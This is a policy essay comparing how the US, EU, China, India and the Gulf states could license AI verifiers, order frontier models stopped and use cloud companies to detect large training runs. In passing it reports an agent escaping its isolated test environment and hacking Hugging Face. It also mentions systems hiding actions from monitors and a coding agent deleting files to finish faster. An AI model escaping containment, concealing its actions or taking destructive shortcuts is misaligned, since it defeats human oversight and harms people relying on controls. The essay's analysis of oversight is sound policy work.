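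Chinese law is tough on private auditors. In 2021 a court in Guangzhou ordered Kangmei Pharmaceutical, which had reported billions of yuan in cash that it did not have, to pay about 2.46 billion yuan ($385 million) to some 52,000 investors, and made its accounting firm jointly liable for the whole amount. A negligent verifier would face greater liability under that approach than under the FRONTIER Act. However, a body set up by the securities regulator brought the case for the investors, and a victim who wanted to sue a ministry's own testing institute could not count on such support.

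### India

India already has a market that resembles the one proposed in the American bill. CERT-In, the agency that receives the country's cyber incident reports, keeps a list of about 200 companies approved to carry out cybersecurity audits, and many regulated businesses must hire one of them. Its 2025 guidelines for these audits include AI systems. India could therefore license AI verifiers through an existing agency, without a new statute. The approved companies know how to find vulnerabilities in a bank's network, but few have tested a model for dangerous capabilities, and the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

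India's best-known audit failure shows what that can lead to. In January 2009 the chairman of Satyam, a large software company, confessed that about 50 billion rupees (roughly $1 billion) of its reported cash did not exist. The auditors, Indian member firms of the PricewaterhouseCoopers network, had approved the accounts for years, relying on false bank balances from Satyam's managers instead of checking directly with the banks.

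American institutions then acted faster than Indian ones. Satyam's shares also traded in New York, and in 2011 American regulators fined the audit firms $7.5 million. Investors in the American shares brought a class action and recovered $125 million from Satyam and $25.5 million from the auditors. Indian shareholders had no equivalent way to sue as a group. India's securities regulator took until 2018 to impose a two-year ban on the firms auditing listed companies, and a tribunal overturned the ban the next year. Parliament responded to the scandal with a 2013 law that lets shareholders bring class actions against auditors, and a new audit regulator opened in 2018.

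Some of the best evidence on how to fix the payment problem also comes from India. In the state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In 2009, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan began an experiment with the state regulator on 473 plants. Plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

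Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 percent. The new system made auditors 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. Plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

A government could copy most of the Gujarat scheme for AI. It could collect a fee from developers, assign verifiers at random and have a second firm repeat part of the work. The FRONTIER Act already allows repeat assessments, but it lets developers choose the verifier. Random assignment needs a reasonable number of competent firms. India had enough to test chimneys, but no country yet has enough to assess frontier models. A pollution reading is also easier to check than a judgement that a model's benefits outweigh its risks. The second team in Gujarat could measure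 the same chimney again, whereas two AI verifiers may honestly disagree about that judgement. Repeat checks would work best for narrower findings, such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen.

### The Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have few domestic organisations that could evaluate a frontier model, so they would probably hire foreign ones. The large accounting and consulting firms already have big offices there, and a ruler could invite specialists from London or San Francisco. Foreign verifiers would bring expertise and a reputation to protect abroad. But they would depend on local licences, visas and contracts, often from the same government that owned the developer.

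Dubai's gold trade illustrates the pressure that private verifiers can face. In 2013 a team from the accounting firm EY, led by partner Amjad Rihan, audited Kaloti, a large local gold refiner, to check that it bought its gold responsibly. The team found that Kaloti had paid billions of dollars in cash and had accepted gold bars coated with silver to get past export controls. Kaloti denied wrongdoing. The Dubai Multi Commodities Centre, a government body that both promoted the gold trade and supervised the refiners, changed its audit guidance in a way that let Kaloti publish less.

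Rihan refused to go along with this, left Dubai because he feared for his safety, and made the findings public. In 2020 the High Court in London awarded him about $11 million in damages against EY companies. A foreign firm with skilled staff had found the problem, so the verification itself worked. The trouble began when the findings embarrassed an industry that the regulator wanted to promote, and the remedy came from a court in another country.

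A verifier of Humain or G42 would have an even more powerful client. In early 2025, Humain's owner, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, barred PricewaterhouseCoopers from new consulting contracts for about a year, reportedly because the firm had tried to recruit a senior auditor from one of the fund's projects. The ban did not cover auditing, but a verifier that earns far more from consulting than from verification would know that a critical report could put its consulting contracts at risk.

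A Gulf government could reduce this risk by paying verifiers in advance, giving them multi-year contracts that it could not cancel, and letting them publish their findings abroad. It might want to do so because foreign customers and chip suppliers would have more trust in a report that the government could not suppress. But the ruler would have to keep those promises after an unwelcome finding, and no local court would enforce them against the state's wishes.

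## Government orders to stop a model

A licensed verifier can find that a model is dangerous but cannot make the developer switch it off. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could force a shutdown by issuing an emergency order. For such a power to be useful and safe, the agency that holds it must be able to recognise a dangerous model, and someone must be able to overrule the agency when it is wrong or acts in bad faith.

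### From the first order to the last appeal

Section 8 of the bill, in the U.S. House text, lets the Secretary suspend or restrict any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". For example, a verifier might refer a new model to the Secretary after finding that it can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus and that a simple trick defeats its safeguards. An order can cover training and internal use as well as sales, or it can bar only biology questions from customers whose identity the developer hasn't checked.

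The Secretary begins with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first. If the Secretary thinks there is no time for that, the order must come with a written explanation. If both sides then use all the time they have, the case runs as follows:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order and must obey it |
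| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order |
| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |
| 225 | The first renewal lapses unless the Secretary renews the order again |

A developer can shorten the provisional order by asking for a hearing on the first day, because the order also lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision. At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. But the Secretary also chooses the hearing officer and makes the decision.

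A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons. The order must also state the condition for ending it, such as a safeguard that withstands a certain test. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets that condition. The bill sets no limit on renewals, but each one needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.

The developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then in the appeals court there. The order stays in force during the challenge unless a judge suspends it. The judges may overturn the order if it is unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious". To decide whether it is arbitrary and capricious, they ask whether the Secretary considered the relevant evidence and explained the decision rationally, not whether they would have made the same decision.

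The fine for disobeying an order is up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about three hours, so the fine alone might not stop a company competing closely with its rivals. The criminal penalty is a stronger deterrent, because anyone who wilfully breaks an order faces up to ten years in prison.

A developer cannot ask a court to review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, so a Secretary who lets the provisional order lapse on day 45 never has to defend it in court. The Secretary must send the order to four congressional committees within three days but doesn't have to publish it. The Secretary could repeat the order only if the facts were materially different, but even one 45-day stop could ruin a product launch.

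The meaning of "imminent" is also unclear. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. The Secretary could argue that any model that poses such a risk today qualifies, even if the disaster is unlikely or years away. Under *Loper Bright*, judges would decide what the words mean without having to defer to the Secretary.

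No order can recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights. The order would cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the original's outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not apply to an unconnected person running a copy on a private computer.

### Stopping a model after an incident, or before release

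On the day the FRONTIER Act reached the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a second bill with a similar aim. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Section 8 assumes that developers have this ability.

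The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It applies to systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at market prices, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Secretary can act only after an incident. An incident can be an unintended action that kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage, or an attempt by the system to hide what it is doing from its monitors.

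In the virus example, Homeland Security would have to wait until someone used the model to cause harm, unless the model had also concealed its abilities or escaped control. But the bill defines loss of control so broadly that it could include any system that pursues a goal its developer did not intend. A coding agent that deleted files to finish a task faster might qualify.

*2026全球AI立法大变局*, by the Chinese legal scholars 刘 and 李 (2026), traces the AI Kill Switch Act to an accident at OpenAI. During a safety test, one of the company's agents broke out of its isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Kelley reported that the same accident prompted the proposal to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act. Yet the AI Kill Switch Act excludes events during structured testing. Its sponsors could reply that the test ended when the agent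 escaped, but they would do better to write that into the bill.

The two bills also restrain officials differently. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act has no expiry date. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request is denied if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. But the company can go straight to the appeals court in Washington, without the other bill's 45-day wait. The best design would probably combine the AI Kill Switch Act's early court access with the other bill's expiry dates.

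The two proposals would conflict if Congress passed both as they stand. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A later law could create another way only by referring expressly to section 8, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not do. A company under a Homeland Security order could therefore argue that the order was void.

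Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, calling for regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington at the time.

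Testing before release requires the developer to show that a model is safe, while an emergency order relies on the government to find the danger. The difference matters most for a model like the one in the virus example, which could do irreversible harm in its first week. Requiring approval also gives officials more influence over a company, since they can hurt it by doing nothing. Amodei recognises this problem and asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

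Approval can fail even in aviation. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day. The EU, India and the UAE announced bans on 12 March, a day before the FAA grounded it. These governments had relied on American experts to judge the aircraft but were able to ground it without American institutions.

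### Whether American agencies could use the power

The federal government's main testing body for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Its $15 million budget is roughly a hundredth of what the FAA's safety office spends. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) credits CAISI and its parent institute with considerable technical expertise, and notes that major developers have agreed to let CAISI test models before release. But these agreements are voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result could withdraw, and the Secretary would then depend on the verifier's report.

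President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House 2026), did not change this. It sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before other trusted partners receive it. It also states that nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The best federal knowledge about cyber risks may therefore be in an intelligence agency, while section 8 would give the Department of Commerce the power to stop a model.

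Supporters of regulation saw the scheme as a first step. In Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, urged Congress to make the reviews mandatory. But the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and called such oversight "government overreach", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. An administration with this view might never use section 8, whatever its experts found.

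Recent Supreme Court decisions would make the power harder to use without a new law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a question of great economic and political importance. Whether to stop a leading AI model would probably be such a question, so officials who tried to do it under an old statute would have a weak legal case. Section 8 would solve this problem because it names the power explicitly.

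In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that anyone the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks to fine for fraud is entitled to a jury trial. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security fine developers up to $20 million a day without going to court, so a developer could object that it is also entitled to a jury. The FRONTIER Act is less open to this objection because the Attorney General would have to seek fines in court.

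### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over military contracts shows how American judges treat a government's claim that an AI company is a security risk. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late February and early March 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

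Anthropic sued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California and won in August. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The government's main claim had been that Anthropic could secretly access models it had already delivered. It later dropped this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. A few days before the ban, Hegseth had suggested forcing the company to supply its models because they were essential to national security.

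The judge concluded that the officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that they had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found the designation arbitrary and capricious.

A month later, the appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result when it reviewed a parallel designation under a different law, which the Yale Journal on Regulation describes as rarely used. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision and that one of the three judges dissented. The majority's reasons had emerged at the hearing in May, where two judges doubted that they could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They suggested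 that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the vendor were together reason enough.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The judges were applying different laws, but they also differed in how willing they were to question officials on national security. This matters for section 8 because appeals would go to the Washington court, the more deferential of the two. That court had already refused in April to suspend the designation while the case went on. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military purchases during a war, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block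 Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. A developer that wanted to keep selling a model while it fought an emergency order would probably lose a similar comparison, and it should lose if the model really could help someone make a virus.

Section 8 would still restrain officials more than the laws in the Anthropic case did. The Secretary could not justify a final order with a general lack of trust, because the order must describe the danger and what would end it. But a developer that suspected retaliation might have to wait up to 45 days to make that claim. The bill allows early lawsuits over whether section 8 itself is constitutional, and it is unclear whether that includes a claim that an official used a valid law to punish a critic.

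The bill also wouldn't stop a government from hurting a company in other ways. Section 8 would not have prevented the supply-chain designation, because that was a decision about whom the military and its contractors could buy from. The US government doesn't own Anthropic, but it is an important customer with considerable power over the company. It may also depend on the models it is supposed to judge. Even during the case, it was discussing sensitive work with Anthropic on the company's new model, Mythos.

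### The European Union

The EU already has a power like the one American legislators are debating. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a danger, and the office can evaluate the model before the Commission acts. The Commission may begin with a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

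A developer that ignores the Commission risks the AI Act's usual maximum fine. For a company with $30 billion in turnover, the American daily fine would take 90 days to reach the same amount. The AI Act sets no expiry date for such measures, so a developer has to persuade the Commission or a court to end them.

Unlike section 8, the AI Act mostly leaves out research and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could therefore keep the virus model away from European customers but would struggle to stop its developer from training it further or using it internally.

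At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, under privacy law, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a way to object to the use of personal data. The order worked quickly because it concerned one country and OpenAI could meet the regulator's conditions. Developers may have no similarly simple remedy for a model that can help make a virus.

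American worries about giving agencies too much power have a European counterpart. In the *Meroni* case of 1958, the EU's Court of Justice held that European institutions may not hand wide discretion to outside bodies. The court relaxed this rule in 2014, when it rejected a British challenge to a law that lets the EU's financial markets agency ban certain trades in an emergency, because the law set precise conditions. The AI Office avoids the problem because it acts for the Commission. If the EU made it an independent agency, as an American reformer might suggest, legislators would need to define an AI emergency as precisely as they defined a financial one.

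A developer has about two months to challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. As under section 8, the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it. On complex technical questions, the judges look for manifest errors rather than deciding the matter again, so the test is close to the American one.

But European judges may accept less certain evidence of danger. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, because it might make human infections harder to treat. The EU's own scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk. Pfizer, the manufacturer, sued and lost in 2002. The court held that the authorities could act before they had full proof, as long as they relied on scientific evidence and explained why they disagreed with the committee. The same approach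 would help the Commission act against a model that had not yet harmed anyone.

So the EU has the power and the restraint, but it may lack the expertise. The AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, and many of them worked on promoting AI or on other parts of the Act. To order a recall, the office would have to explain to a court why a model is dangerous when the developer, with many more specialists, insists it isn't. More money and outside evaluators could fix this without any change to European institutions. More expertise would not solve the separate political problem of whether the Commission is willing to confront an American company.

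### China

China comes closer than the United States to Amodei's system of approval before release. A company can't safely launch a public chatbot until the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) accepts its safety assessment, although the filing is officially only a registration. Under a 2024 technical standard, at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a list of forbidden questions. A model could pass these tests and still explain how to make a virus if the test questions didn't cover that topic.

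The CAC can also suspend a service after its release. Its action against Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, helps show how far this power extends. Didi raised $4.4 billion on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 June 2021. Two days later the CAC opened a security review and barred Didi from registering new users, and two days after that it ordered app stores to remove the app. In July 2022 it fined the company about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). Didi could not register new users again until January 2023, more than 18 months after the first order.

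The CAC eventually listed 16 violations, mostly concerning personal data, but did not disclose the alleged threats to national security. Didi accepted the fine and thanked the authorities. It had little choice, because the Data Security Law of 2021 makes data security review decisions final.

Regulators had acted even faster against the payments company Ant Group. Its founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. On 3 November, two days before Ant was due to sell at least $34 billion of shares, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale, citing changes in the regulatory environment. The regulators had real concerns about Ant, which arranged huge numbers of consumer loans while banks carried most of the risk. But because of the timing, outsiders could not tell how much the speech, rather than the loans, had influenced the decision.

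Someone who worries only about catastrophes might see this as an advantage. A Chinese official could stop the virus model in an afternoon, with no hearing officer or deadline to delay the order. The official could probably also stop research and internal use, which the rules for public services don't cover, because few companies would ignore an informal request from the authorities.

Limits on the government's power to stop a model also matter for safety. A developer that discovers a danger will hesitate to report it if the result might be an 18-month shutdown with no appeal. Under the American bill, the developer knows what would end the order, which gives it a reason to cooperate. These limits are therefore the main thing China lacks. The state has plenty of technical experts, but would need to direct more of their testing at catastrophic risks.

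### India

India's strongest power to stop an online service is section 69A of its Information Technology Act, which lets the central government block public access to online information for reasons such as national security and public order. A committee of officials normally hears the affected company first. In an emergency, the government can block first and take the case to the committee within 48 hours, much as the American Secretary could issue a provisional order without warning.

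The government used the emergency procedure on 29 June 2020, two weeks after a deadly border clash with China, to ban 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, which had around 200 million Indian users. The companies could explain themselves only afterwards, and the bans became permanent in January 2021. A model that helps people make biological weapons would probably also fall under national security. But section 69A concerns public access to information, so it would not let officials halt a model's training or a company's internal use of it.

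In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld section 69A because it has safeguards, including a requirement that the government give written reasons, which a company can challenge in court. But the government often keeps the reasons confidential, and judges have been lenient toward it. When Twitter challenged several blocking orders, the Karnataka High Court dismissed the case in 2023 and ordered the company to pay 5 million rupees (about $60,000), partly because it had been slow to obey. India has the institutions an American drafter would look for, but they may restrain the government less than their written powers suggest.

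India's attempt to require government approval before release failed within weeks. In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot angered the government with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. On 1 March the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling platforms to get explicit government permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Since nobody can make a language model fully reliable, the requirement could have covered all of them.

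Start-up founders and investors protested at once. Lawyers pointed out that the Information Technology Act, which the ministry cited, gives it no power to license AI models. On 4 March a minister said the advisory applied only to large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label unreliable models.

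The ministry backed down under public criticism, without a court's involvement, because it wanted to encourage the industry. Public criticism is a less dependable check than a judge, because it protects popular start-ups better than an unpopular foreign company.

The advisory also did not say who would examine the models or what they would need to do to pass. The ministry had no staff ready to test them. India announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025, but it is a network of universities and research bodies rather than a single laboratory with its own inspectors. For a law like section 8, India would need a clear legal power over training and internal use, as well as the expertise to use that power. Parliament could create the power in one session, but the expertise will take longer.

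### The Gulf

The UAE and Saudi governments could easily order a foreign company to stop. In August 2010 the UAE's telecoms regulator announced that it would suspend BlackBerry's messaging, email and web services from 11 October because it couldn't monitor their encrypted data. Within days, Saudi Arabia ordered its telecoms companies to block BlackBerry's messenger. Both governments dropped their bans after talks with the manufacturer, whose details remained largely secret. The regulators never had to defend their orders in court, and the final terms depended on what each government wanted from the company.

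An order to a state-owned developer would be simpler still. Saudi Arabia's oil company, Aramco, had worked for nearly four years towards a production capacity of 13 million barrels a day. In January 2024 the energy ministry told it to stay at 12 million, and Aramco announced the change without public dispute. If the Saudi leadership decided that one of Humain's models was too dangerous and ordered the company to stop it, Humain would presumably obey just as quickly.

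In Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi, the people who would issue the order also want the model to succeed. Section 8 assumes that the Secretary of Commerce loses little personally when a developer has to stop. Humain's chairman, the crown prince, is also Saudi Arabia's prime minister, so an official who recommended a stop would be telling the head of government that his own company had made a dangerous product. In Abu Dhabi, the national security adviser should be the official most alarmed by a dangerous model, but as G42's chairman he would also have to explain the model's failure to investors.

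Court review would not help much in the Gulf, because courts protect companies from the state, and AI developers there rarely need that protection. The Gulf lacks an expert body that can warn the ruler of a danger without first asking the developer's owners. A government could create one by decree and recruit foreign specialists, as the UAE did for nuclear power. It set up a regulator in 2009, separate from the state company that owns the reactors, and hired William Travers to lead it, who had been the senior staff official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

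The UAE had strong reasons to accept a strict nuclear regulator. It needed foreign reactors and fuel, and its suppliers wanted proof that the plants would be safe. An AI developer in Abu Dhabi, by contrast, can release a model without a foreign supplier's approval. The institute that builds Abu Dhabi's Falcon models also publishes their weights, so even an absolute ruler can't recall a model once people in other countries have downloaded it.

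## Cloud companies as checkpoints for large training runs

A government can't issue an emergency order about a dangerous model it doesn't know exists. Officials could learn about the model from the developer, from a verifier that the developer pays, or from an employee willing to take the risk of telling them. They could also ask the cloud company that rents out the chips. Training a frontier model usually takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, so the company will notice a customer using that many.

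### What a cloud company can see

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for regulating AI through its hardware, because officials can find, count and withhold chips much more easily than data or algorithms, and only a few companies make the best chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to cloud companies, which would protect models from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, verify who the customers are and what they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules.

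The researchers based the idea on banks, which must identify their customers and report certain transactions to the government. A cloud company already knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because it charges for them. Heim and colleagues think this information is probably enough to distinguish a large training run from answering users' questions, and to estimate the run's size. But without access to the customer's code and data, the company can't tell what the model is learning or whether anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities. Officials could use the company's report to find a large training run, but they would still have to investigate the model.

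### How to count a training run

A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a legal duty begins. The size of a training run is:

Operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Suppose a developer rents 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. In a number format commonly used for training, each chip can perform up to 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. Utilization is the share of this peak that the chips achieve in practice, here 40 percent. The total is:

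30,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10^26

This is just above the usual American threshold of 10^26 operations and about ten times the EU's threshold. At $2 per chip per hour, the developer would pay $144 million, so the cloud company could hardly overlook the run.

The cloud company knows how many chips ran and for how many days, but it may have to estimate utilization. At 35 percent utilization, the same run comes to 0.90 × 10^26 and falls below the American threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, assumes utilization of 15 to 35 percent in its cost estimates for two Chinese developers. Regulators could avoid arguments about utilization by requiring a report whenever a customer's chips could have reached the threshold at full speed. 30,000 H100s would reach it in 39 days.

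A developer could also train the basic model on one company's chips and refine it on another's, so that neither company would see a run above 10^26. Bank customers use a similar trick when they split cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 at which American banks must file a report. Congress made this a crime in 1986. A compute rule would need a similar ban and an agency that adds up the reports from different companies.

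### The American rule of January 2024

On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. Hackers had been renting American servers, attacking American targets from them and quickly moving on. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI extended this policy to large training runs.

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined both orders in one proposed rule. American cloud companies would have to check foreign customers' identities and make foreign resellers do the same. They would also have to tell the department when they knew a foreign customer could use their service to train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The department would decide which technical features defined such a model. It could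 also restrict access for particular foreigners, or for customers from a country with many hackers.

Some commenters on an earlier outline doubted that identity checks would stop skilled hackers. Others warned that foreign customers would switch to cloud companies outside the United States.

For AI safety, the bigger weakness was that the rule did not cover American customers. The two presidents had relied on emergency economic powers, which Congress designed for foreign threats. Cloud companies would not have had to report a training run by OpenAI or Anthropic, although Biden's order separately required such developers to report to the government themselves. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to report on domestic customers too, partly so that officials could check what developers told them. Such a requirement would probably need a new statute.

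Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. This removed the basis for the training reports but left Trump's own order on identity checks in place. Two months later, the Department of Commerce had still not finalized its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* ("KYC" is short for "know your customer").

The department took a narrower approach that May. Under its new guidance, according to the sanctions-risk research company Kharon, American cloud services for AI developers headquartered in China may need a licence if the provider knows of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that access to large amounts of compute can be a warning sign that companies must resolve. An American cloud company may therefore have to question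 a Chinese customer about a large training run, but the guidance gives it no reason to report one by an American developer.

### Strong models below the threshold

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter, to decide which models regulators should hear about and examine. The 10^26 threshold was not chosen as the point where models become dangerous. The paper also advises regulators to update the threshold and add other measures.

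When Biden's order set a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, no known model had reached it. Leaked data in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, then its best model, on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At 35 percent utilization, that is about 2 × 10^25 operations. Most people expected later models to pass the threshold easily. In early 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note quoted by the programmer Willison (2025).

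On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN 2026). The post adds that the figure includes the later stages of training.

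Epoch AI explains that when the EU drafted the AI Act, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Developers now get more of their gains from training on a stronger model's answers, from synthetic data, and from extra training in reasoning. Existing rules often don't count the compute behind these methods. If one model produces training data for another, it's unclear which model's total should include the compute used to produce it.

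Anthropic's disclosure also affects other American proposals. The duties in California, New York and Illinois to publish a report on each new frontier model do not apply to a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce no power to stop such a model. The bill's rule against lowering the threshold now looks like a mistake.

Lowering the threshold also has drawbacks. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs by the end of 2028. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the same threshold proposed in the US would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He said it was about 100 times below the compute used to train the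 leading models. Kaplan's statement four days later shows that the gap is less than tenfold for many Claude models.

How much this damages the proposal depends on which abilities a regulator is worried about. backslashN thinks the news is very bad for any agreement that relies on monitoring compute, because dangerous training may soon fit into clusters that nobody monitors. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the most dangerous abilities may still require more compute. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that methods discovered since could cut this to 10^26. A regulator worried about models of that strength could keep the present threshold for a while, but would have to lower it as methods improved.

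A cloud company could easily notice a run of 5 × 10^25 operations, which would take 15,000 H100s about 100 days. But other customers run jobs of that size too, for instance to train video generators or the software that recommends posts on social media. A lower threshold would therefore produce many reports unrelated to frontier models, and the agency would need enough experts to sort them.

The developers' own measures would not help a cloud company. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a month earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and it reflects the model's quality more directly than the number of operations does. But the developer has to calculate it, so a government that replaced compute with loss would again have to trust what the developer reported.

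### Who owns the chips in the United States

The cloud proposal works best if a few private companies own most of the world's AI chips, if they are independent of both the developers and the state, and if a single government can regulate them all.

Ownership is certainly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. They are much less independent of the developers, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) makes clear. The table combines its account of where five American developers get their compute with what is known about their investors:

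| Developer | Main sources of compute | Relationship with the company that would report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents, mainly from large cloud companies such as Microsoft | Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Rents from Amazon, Google and others, including xAI | Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Google and xAI compete with it |
| Google DeepMind | Google's own data centres | Same company |
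| Meta | Mostly its own data centres, with some rented compute | Mostly the same company |
| xAI | Mostly its own data centres in Memphis | Same company |

Heim and colleagues foresaw part of this problem and would apply the same duties to companies that use their own chips. But a report by Google on its own training run is self-reporting, like a published safety framework. The report's accuracy depends on the penalty for lying and the chance of being caught.

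Even a separate cloud company may not want to report a good customer. Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for data-centre space, and few suppliers would risk that much income over a doubtful case. Banks have similar temptations. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to failures that had let criminals launder hundreds of millions of dollars through its American branches, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. TD neglected its checks to save money, even though the United States has had laws against money laundering for decades and examiners inspect banks regularly. No agency has comparable examiners for cloud companies.

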